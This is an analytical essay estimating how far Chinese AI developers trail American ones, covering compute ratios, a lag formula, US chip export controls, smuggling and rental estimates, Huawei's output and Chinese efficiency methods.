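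A single training run is the easiest part for Chinese developers to match. If each B300-equivalent sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the average leading Chinese developer could do a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, in about 45 days. But it would have to use all its chips, leaving none for experiments or customers. The average leading American developer could do the same run in the same time with under a tenth of its chips, leaving more than 1.2 million for other work.

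RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that even if Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about ten times as many AI workers. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 units to China's 0.5).

### What the final runs of known models used

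Epoch AI estimates training compute for individual models and labels each figure by how well the evidence supports it. "Speculative" is the weakest label in the table.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
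| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |

These figures are a poor guide to which model is better. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as R1, but the two had nearly the same ECI score, partly because the tested version of Grok 3, unlike R1, didn't reason step by step. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, if the speculative figures are right. GPT-5's final training run was also smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's total research spending was rising.

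Only a rough estimate of training compute is possible for Kimi K3, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's September list. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* reports that the model has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion for each token. At six FLOP per parameter in use, each trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Moonshot has not published the number of tokens. If it was 30 trillion, the pretraining run took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4's run more than three years earlier. Wallstreetcn thinks Moonshot has no large installation of Nvidia's newer systems but does have thousands of chips of the H100's generation, which would be enough for a run of that size.

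### From a ratio to months

Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor *g* every year, and the follower always has 1/*R* as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its own compute has grown by a factor of *R*. If that takes *L* years, then *g*ᴸ = *R*, and so

$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (*g* = 5). If one side has ten times as much compute as the other (*R* = 10), the lag at that growth rate is 12 × ln 10 / ln 5, or about 17 months.

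Developers also find better algorithms, which researchers often assume cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency, then grows 15-fold a year, and the lag is 12 × 2.30/2.71, or about 10 months. This holds only if both sides get each new algorithm at the same time, so that the follower can use the latest methods while its stock of chips is still catching up.

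If *h* is the yearly growth in compute, *a* is the yearly gain from algorithms, and the follower gets each algorithm *d* years late, the lag in years is

$$L = \frac{\ln R + d \ln a}{\ln h + \ln a}$$

With no delay this gives a lag of 10 months, and with a six-month delay, 12.6 months. If algorithms arrive as late as the compute does, *d* equals *L* and the lag is again 17 months. The lag therefore depends heavily on whether American developers can keep their methods secret.

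The fivefold growth rate may also be out of date. The table shows the results for *R* = 10 at other growth rates, most of them from Epoch AI's latest data.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Lag if algorithms arrive as late as compute | Lag if both sides share algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity, 2026 | 2.6× | 29 months | 13 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 25 months | 13 months |
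| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 20 months | 11 months |
| OpenAI's compute, 2025 | 4.5× | 18 months | 11 months |
| Frontier training runs since 2020 | 5× | 17 months | 10 months |

A given ratio is worth more months when compute grows more slowly, because the follower takes longer to multiply its compute tenfold. The growth rates for individual developers fit best here, since Pilz and Khan's ratio compares developers' total compute. Spending growth probably understates compute growth, because a dollar buys more computing each year.

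The error in *R* matters about as much. At 15-fold growth, a ratio between 6 and 18 implies a lag of 8 to 13 months. Each doubling of the ratio adds about three months if algorithms are shared, and about five if China gets them as late as it gets the compute. Rhodium's strict scenario for 2027, in which the ratio is 12 instead of 6, would lengthen the lag by three to five months once it had taken full effect.

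### Why the observed lag is shorter

At 15-fold growth, a lag of five to eight months corresponds to a ratio of only 3 to 6. Chinese developers would need to get between 1.6 and 3.2 times as much out of each unit of compute as American ones to reach that with a tenth of the chips. Several things could explain the difference:

- Chinese developers train more efficiently than the formula assumes, or they learn from the outputs of American models. The training-compute figures suggest that this is a large part of the answer.
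- Chinese developers may spend less of their compute on customers. If they devote 80% of it to research and American developers devote half, the research ratio is about 6 and the lag about eight months.
- Models released in 2026 depend partly on chips from earlier years. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a forecasting group estimates that the United States had five times China's compute in 2024. That ratio would give seven months.
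- The ratio between developers may be smaller than ten. Parrack puts a leading American developer's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5, which would give a lag of 5.6 months. That is well outside Pilz and Khan's interval, so at least one of the two estimates is probably wrong or counts something different.
- The measured lag may be too short, since it leaves out unreleased models.

Faster growth alone is unlikely to explain the seven-month lag. Effective compute would have to grow about 52-fold a year for a tenfold difference in compute to produce a lag that short. With hardware growing fivefold a year, algorithms would have to improve tenfold a year, and those improvements would have to reach Chinese developers immediately.

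The formula also treats capability as depending only on effective compute. That can be badly wrong for a single pair of models, such as Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's figures imply that Grok 4 used about 120 times as much training compute, which would be a 21-month lead at 15-fold annual growth. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later and scored within 2.4 ECI points of it. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier." The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 days later. K3 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models, so SemiAnalysis was right in the narrow sense that it had not reached the frontier. But Moonshot, a start-up with about 300 employees, had come closer than a tenfold compute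 gap would suggest.

### Pooling compute in one project

How good a country's best model is depends less on the country's total computing power than on how much one developer can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. China could therefore make up for part of its shortage by putting most of its chips into one national project.

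AI Futures Project estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, and expects the shares to stay about the same through 2027. It supposes that China pools two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world total, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. That company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the Chinese project, even though the United States has five times as many as China. The group expects China to be three to six months behind in this scenario. The formula gives a lag of three to five months with *g* = 5, and two to three with *g* = 15.

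The shares now appear to overstate China's compute. If the United States still has 75% of the world's compute, and has eight times as much as China when counted by user, China has a little over 9%. Two-thirds of that is about 6% of the world's compute, and the leading American company would have 2.4 to 3.2 times as much. At 15-fold annual growth, that lead is worth four to five months. Pooling would still greatly reduce China's lag from the ten months that a tenfold ratio implies.

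Pooling China's chips in a single project would be hard. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that many developers share the supply of Chinese-made chips, and that the chips tend to have many defects. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more electricity and make it harder to divide up the work. Companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot would also have to give up chips they need for their own models and customers. AI Futures Project assumed that pooling would begin in 2026, but China's best models that year still came from competing companies.

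The United States could pool its compute as well. AI Futures Project assumes this barely happens, and calls that assumption conservative. If both countries pooled the same share of their compute, the ratio between the two pools would again be the national ratio. Parrack thinks the United States wouldn't need to pool, because each American frontier developer could use a small fraction of its own compute to match a Chinese research effort that used half of China's. That seems optimistic. If the United States has 75% of the world's compute and nine times as much as China, half of China's compute is about 4% of the world total. At its share in late 2025, OpenAI would need 28% to 42% of its compute to match that.

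## Where Chinese developers get their chips under export controls

A Chinese company that wants advanced chips can buy American ones under licence, smuggle them, rent them in another country or buy Chinese ones. The table gives a rough size for each source in B300-equivalents. For comparison, the Institute for Progress estimates 130,000 per leading Chinese developer, which comes to 650,000 for the top five.

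| Source | Estimate | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s sold by October 2026 | At most about 110,000 chips | 44,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 chips | 240,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, in total | More than 1.5 gigawatts | About 540,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | Three-eighths of the compute inside China | – |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | – | 62,000–160,000 |

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

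In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, banned sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire describes the aim as keeping China from developing or running AI models at scale. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections between chips kept them just within the limits.

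A second rule, announced in October 2023 and in force from November, changed the technical limits to cover those chips as well. It also required exporters to notify the government before selling certain chips just under the new limits, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Exporters now needed a licence to send a controlled chip to a company headquartered in China, wherever in the world the chip was going. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, notes that BIS had to confirm this in May 2026 because the government's retreat from a later rule had left it unclear whether exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences.

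Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, a weakened H200. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which amounted to a ban. It changed its mind in July and in August agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the H20.

On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026, under which it reviews each application individually. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the total processing power of the exported chips can be no more than half that of the chips shipped to American customers. The rule's text in the Federal Register requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United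 States, and requires the exporter to list any Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley, which recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, judges that the new rule limits such rentals but does not end them.

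The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s.

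For a frontier developer, 760 H200s is very few. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second each, they would take about two years to do a training run of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the rough estimate for Kimi K3. The threshold counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between connected sites. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American-owned users.

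Several gaps remain. The main requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the chips' intended use. Rentals under the threshold need no licence, and commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions", a mild threat to an operator that already has its chips. Chinese companies can also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

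### Licensed purchases

Sales under the H200 licences have so far been small. The first chips went to China in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026 and brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, as Stan reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). In the next quarter, licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

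Sales over the two quarters come to at most $3.3 billion. At a guessed price of $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 110,000 H200s. Press reports suggest a similar quantity. Washington approved ten buyers and let each have up to 100,000 chips, but ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each by August, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

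A much larger number, about 600,000 H200s, got as far as Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports because it did not want to rely more heavily on American technology. If the five leading Chinese developers shared the whole stock equally, each would have about 178,000 B300-equivalents instead of 130,000. The compute ratio between leading American and Chinese developers would drop from 10.5 to 7.7. According to the formula in the previous section, this would eventually shorten China's lag by 1.4 months if both countries share algorithms and by 2.3 months if China gets algorithms as late as it gets compute.

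But the stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, more than five times the licensed sales Nvidia has reported. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors have yet to sell most of them. Otherwise, the stock is probably smaller than the two sources believe.

### How SemiAnalysis infers smuggling

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is public because importers have little reason to hide restricted servers from Chinese customs. They may be helping to break American law without breaking Chinese law.

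Nanos and his co-authors start from the fact that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records leaving for China. The figures differ because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as an import from Taiwan in the Chinese figures and an export to Malaysia in the Taiwanese ones. The gap therefore shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but by itself it doesn't prove smuggling. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

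The shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, about the price of a server with eight advanced AI chips and far more than that of an ordinary server. This average also rose sharply in 2026 and is now above the American one. Nanos and colleagues conclude that at least $11 billion of AI servers reached China this way in 2026.

$11 billion would buy 27,500 eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips. That is about 90,000 B300-equivalents if all the chips are H200s and 220,000 if they are all B300s. The 1.5-gigawatt total is larger because it also draws on private data and includes other routes. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts correspond to 690,000 B300-equivalents, then 1.5 gigawatts correspond to about 540,000, equal to more than 80% of the compute the five leading Chinese developers are thought to have. If SemiAnalysis is right, smuggling may be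 China's largest source of advanced chips, or the usual estimates of Chinese compute are too low.

These figures are uncertain. Outsiders can't check SemiAnalysis's private sources, and the company sells the model that produced the total. An average price doesn't show which chips were in a particular server or which company finally bought them. Some expensive servers might contain chips that were legal to sell, although licensed H200s probably don't explain the shipments from Malaysia, because those chips were supposed to pass through the United States first. But the public figure could also be too low, because it leaves out chips re-exported from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest route.

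Enforcement was weak until recently. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that the authorities can't track chips at scale and that buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and intermediaries. Rhodium Group describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Press reports said the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to them.

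Suppliers have also become more cautious. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related data centres. Estimates of past smuggling may therefore be of little use in predicting smuggling in 2027.

### Renting chips abroad

If Chinese companies lost all the chips they rent abroad, the ratio of US to Chinese national compute would rise from 8 to 11. That would add 1.4 months to China's lag if both sides share algorithms and 2.4 months if they don't. The Hong Kong stockpile would shorten the lag by almost exactly as much.

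By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that operators had delayed or cancelled since the new rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). OpenAI's entire cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, though the comparison is loose because cloud contracts often run for several years and some of the delayed projects may also have had other customers.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models inside China and run them for users from data centres overseas. That would fit the new rule fairly well, because a large training run needs thousands of linked chips, far above the threshold, but an operator could serve users from separate, unlinked sites with a few hundred chips each. Developers would then need to keep their best chips in China for training, and rented chips would do less to help them catch up with the frontier.

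### What limits Chinese production

The US government can't block sales of Chinese chips to Chinese companies, so it tries to slow production by restricting chipmakers' access to the machines and parts they need. These restrictions affect production at three points.

Factories print circuits onto a silicon wafer with light, one layer at a time. For the finest layers, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use 193-nanometre light and print fine layers in several passes, which takes longer and makes errors more likely. McGuire judges that this leaves SMIC stuck at the "7-nanometre" generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100.

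Errors reduce the yield, which is the share of chips that work. If a wafer has *D* randomly scattered defects per square centimetre, the chance that a chip with an area of *A* square centimetres has none is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

If defects double from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimetre, the yield of a six-square-centimetre chip falls from 55% to 30%, while the yield of a one-square-centimetre phone chip falls only from 90% to 82%. AI chips are among the largest made, so a less precise factory has the most trouble with them.

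Each processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory placed next to it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have dominated the market for this memory, and the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could produce up to 1.5 million dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in 2025. That would be enough for 750,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each. But SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked the memory for the rest.

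Some of the silicon was also foreign. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies that it was not supposed to make for Huawei. That would be enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs, or several years' worth at Huawei's 2025 pace. Huawei's sales may therefore be a poor measure of how many chips SMIC can make. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to get chips made in foreign factories again.

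### Huawei's production compared with Nvidia's

McGuire multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. The table shows how many chips he assumes Huawei makes in a median case, which is at the high end of public estimates, and in an aggressive case, which doubles the median number.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
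| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's computing power, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. It shrinks even though Huawei doubles its production about every year, because Nvidia's chips improve so quickly. In late 2025 the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the companies' plans imply that it will be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's planned new chips for 2026 were less powerful on paper than its 910C. According to DeepSeek researchers, the 910C has performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100 in practice.

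These forecasts are a year old, but a later estimate is similar. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei in 2026, or 1% to 2% of the roughly 6.89 million it cites for the American side. Huawei's whole output for the year could equip about one leading Chinese developer at its present size. If the reported stock is right, the chips Beijing is keeping waiting in Hong Kong have more total computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

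Optimists about Chinese chips argue that Huawei can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, and the planned Atlas 950 SuperPod links 8,192 newer chips. McGuire replies that even in his aggressive case, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 Atlas 950 SuperPods by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks with 72 of its best chips in each. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors but only level with China in AI models.

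Still, comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's may be a poor way to judge whether China can stay close. A tenth of the low Hudson estimate is 6,200 B300-equivalents. If each performed 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, they could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about five weeks. Real Huawei systems would probably take longer, because linking so many chips wastes some of their computing power and developers know Nvidia's software better. But Huawei already makes enough chips for several Chinese developers to train models of that size. It doesn't make enough for them to also run as many experiments and serve as many paying customers as American developers do.

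### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group considers two American policies, each with a weak and a strong increase in Chinese chip production. Under the transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, it enforces the limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The last column shows China's compute as a share of America's, calculated from the compute ratio.

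| American policy | Chinese production | Compute ratio in 2030 | China's share of US compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Strong | 3 | 33% |
| Transactional | Weak | 5 | 20% |
| Strict | Strong | 5 | 20% |
| Strict | Weak | 17 | 6% |

In these scenarios, American policy and Chinese production affect China's share about equally by 2030. Strong production adds 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy, and lenient policy also adds 13 or 14 points whether production is strong or weak.

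The effect on the lag differs more between the policies because it depends on the ratio, so each extra chip helps China most when it has few others. Strong Chinese production would shorten the lag by five to nine months under the strict policy, compared with two to four under the transactional policy. The strict policy is therefore riskier, because a good result depends much more on Huawei failing and Chinese production staying weak.

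Rhodium expects an outcome between these two scenarios. Washington would not commit to either policy, because it worries about Chinese retaliation and because influence in the White House shifts, while Beijing would continue to build up its own industry. Both scenarios also assume that the United States closes off smuggling and unregulated remote access, which it has only begun to do.

### Is the supply of chips a binding constraint?

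Prices suggest that chips are scarce in China. In late October 2026, a mainland seller quoted about three times the previous year's price for an eight-chip H200 server, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), but nobody confirmed a sale. A university procurement result published that month listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $60,000. That is about double the guess of $30,000 for Nvidia's own price, but the university's price may include taxes, the 25% American tariff and the dealer's margin.

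Chinese policy also contributed to the shortage at the time. The US government was willing to license H200s, and hundreds of thousands were reportedly waiting nearby, so the Chinese government was largely responsible for the scarcity of that chip in China. American rules still kept out Nvidia's better chips. Both governments' restrictions can limit supply at the same time, so relaxing only one government's would help less than the price suggests.

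Buyers get around the controls by shipping servers through third countries and renting computing power from overseas operators, and SemiAnalysis's figures imply that they spend billions of dollars a year doing so. This is stronger evidence that Chinese chips are not an adequate substitute. But smuggling on that scale has also given Chinese developers a good part of the computing power that the controls were supposed to deny them.

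Chinese executives say much the same. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently, by McGuire's account, in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. The Hudson Institute reports similar statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. A company that trails its rivals has an obvious reason to blame a shortage. But such statements also help American officials argue that the controls are working, so executives who want the controls lifted might be expected to play the shortage down.

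An effect on the lag itself is much harder to see. The October 2023 rule tightened the controls, yet the lag at release fell from about 14 months in May 2024 to between four and seven months from late 2025. This does not prove that the controls failed, because changes in chip supply take a long time to affect the models that developers release. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on H800s, which Nvidia had been able to sell to China until late 2023. Developers also had TSMC's dies, smuggled chips and rented ones, and their methods were improving. Nobody knows how short the lag would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

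We can't learn much from the loosening of 2026 yet either. Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten days before the end of the first quarter in which any licensed H200s reached China, so those chips can't explain the model's success. The small deliveries could still matter later. Ten thousand H200s could do a training run of Kimi K3's estimated size in about 55 days, and a developer would then need more time for reinforcement learning and testing. Any effect would probably appear in models released from late 2026 onwards.

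For the same reason, the November rule can't have caused the widening gap on Artificial Analysis's index that autumn. Existing data centres can keep serving Chinese customers until 17 February 2027, and developers will still release models they have already trained. An illustration in Parekh (2026), from the newsletter *AI*, shows the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months as smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models all become harder to get. If that happens, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the chips, because the other restrictions arrived at almost the same time.

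### The argument that controls speed up self-reliance

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls will make China self-sufficient sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. Nvidia would gain from selling more chips, but the argument is still worth considering. Companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. Their engineers also adapt their software to Huawei's hardware, which makes it easier to stay with Huawei. When the administration allowed H200 sales, BIS made a related argument, that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The American Action Forum adds that complying with controls costs American companies money and that the controls may reduce their market share abroad.

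Chip scarcity may also encourage more efficient software. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, cites DeepSeek's R1 as a sign of this, since it came close to OpenAI's o1 without the best chips. But the same article reports that critics fear American companies could help fund the companies that replace them by selling chips.

McGuire's figures suggest that China already can't make enough Ascend 910Cs to meet demand, so sending Huawei more customers doesn't produce more chips this year. The factories don't have enough chipmaking tools and memory, both of which fall under separate export controls. Washington could in principle allow chip sales while restricting tools, or do the reverse, and the self-reliance argument is much weaker against controls on tools. Over a decade, though, guaranteed customers would give Chinese toolmakers and memory companies a reason to invest that they might not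 have if Nvidia could sell freely. This is the most plausible part of Huang's case, but there is little evidence yet about how large the effect is.

Beijing restricted imports of the H200 in 2026, which is awkward for both sides of the debate over chip sales. It weakens the argument that selling chips keeps China dependent. It also casts doubt on McGuire's claim that China's earlier refusal of H20s was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because the H200 is a far better chip and Chinese companies wanted it, although Beijing may still be bargaining for something better. McGuire also warned that if Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. That has not happened, as licensed sales by late October were probably under 4% of the three million.

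If Huang is right, strict controls would cause Chinese chip production to succeed and lenient ones would cause it to fail. In Rhodium's scenarios, the compute ratio would then be 12 in 2027 under strict controls and 6 or 7 under lenient ones, but 5 in 2030 under either policy. After 2030, the lenient policy could become the better one for the United States, because China would still depend on chips that Washington could cut off, whereas under strict controls it would have its own chip industry.

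The choice therefore depends partly on when a lead in compute matters most. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help, so they want the largest possible lead in the next few years. Huang regards AI building its own successors as another normal step in AI development. On his view, it makes sense to trade some of the lead now for influence over China later, if Beijing agrees to buy the chips.

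## Efficient training and learning from American models' outputs

To trail by only five to eight months with about a tenth of the compute, Chinese developers need to get 1.6 to 3.2 times as much out of each unit of compute as American developers do. They could do this by improving their engineering, training on American models' answers, or copying methods that others have already tested.

An engineering gain shortens Chinese developers' lag only while American developers lack it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a threefold gain that only Chinese developers have shortens the lag by about five months. Once American developers adopt it too, their effective compute also triples and the advantage disappears.

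### Using part of the network for each token

An ordinary neural network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of the network into many small parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion (3%) for each token. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 33 times as much compute.

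The saving is smaller than that, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters would also perform better. The idle experts still take up memory. Google researchers published the modern version of the method in 2017, and American companies also use it, including xAI in Grok-1 and OpenAI in its open-weight gpt-oss models.

### Cheaper attention

Attention is the step in which a model compares the current token with earlier ones to determine which matter. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to keep a record of every earlier token, called the cache, in memory.

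Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version in which a small, fast component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one in 64. The indexer must still score every earlier token, so total computation falls by less than a factor of 64. V4 also merges the records of neighbouring tokens. At a length of one million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOP per token and 10% of its cache, even though it uses more parameters.

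*Every Attention Matters* (2025) explains that linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, so memory use stays constant and computation grows only in proportion to length. But a fixed-size summary loses detail, so Moonshot's Kimi Linear has one layer of full attention for every three linear ones. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes this ratio as Moonshot's best compromise between efficiency and accuracy. Because three-quarters of the layers need no growing cache, the cache shrinks by about 75%, the bottom of the 75–90% range in *Exact Linear Attention* (2026). That paper also reports that Kimi Linear produces a token in 1.84 milliseconds at a length of one million tokens, compared with 11.48 milliseconds for an older design.

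These savings matter most for agents, which process very long texts, and for reinforcement learning on long tasks. They help much less with pretraining, which mostly uses shorter passages.

American developers can use these methods too. *KVBuffer* (2026) tests its software on Nvidia's Nemotron-3 as well as Alibaba's Qwen3.5, because both mix linear and full attention. Adding sparse attention to a finished model also takes relatively little extra training. DeepSeek used 946 billion tokens, about 6% of the number it had used to pretrain V3, and found little or no loss of quality. Outsiders don't know exactly which methods OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use in their closed models, but all three companies can read DeepSeek's instructions.

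### Low-precision arithmetic

Developers can also store each parameter in fewer bits. At 16 bits each, V4 Pro's parameters would take up 3.2 terabytes and require 23 H200s to hold them in memory. At 4 bits, they would fit on six. DeepSeek uses 4-bit numbers for most of the experts, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in a 4-bit format. Chan points out that using too few bits can make a model worse.

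This method may help American developers more. DeepSeek says that V4's combination of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers runs no faster on existing chips than 8-bit numbers alone, so for now the 4-bit format mainly saves memory. Nvidia's newest chips, which Chinese companies can't legally buy, are much faster when all the numbers are 4-bit.

Some Chinese engineering compensates for weaker hardware. In a mixture-of-experts model, the subnetworks called experts have to exchange data when they are on different chips, which takes longer over the slower connections of Nvidia's H800. DeepSeek wrote software that sends data for some experts while others are still computing. The software sped up ordinary inference by 1.5 to 1.73 times and some reinforcement-learning work by up to 1.96 times, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek published the Nvidia version, so American developers can use it too.

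### Are Chinese models still more efficient?

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, as saying that Chinese developers had cut the cost of attention tenfold, while American developers at first used large amounts of compute on an inefficient technique. In the same article, Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures AI use, finds that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost. But by December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was beating China's GLM-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index at a fifth of GLM's cost per task. The two comparisons use different tasks, but the second makes it hard to believe that Chinese developers still have a large efficiency advantage in serving users.

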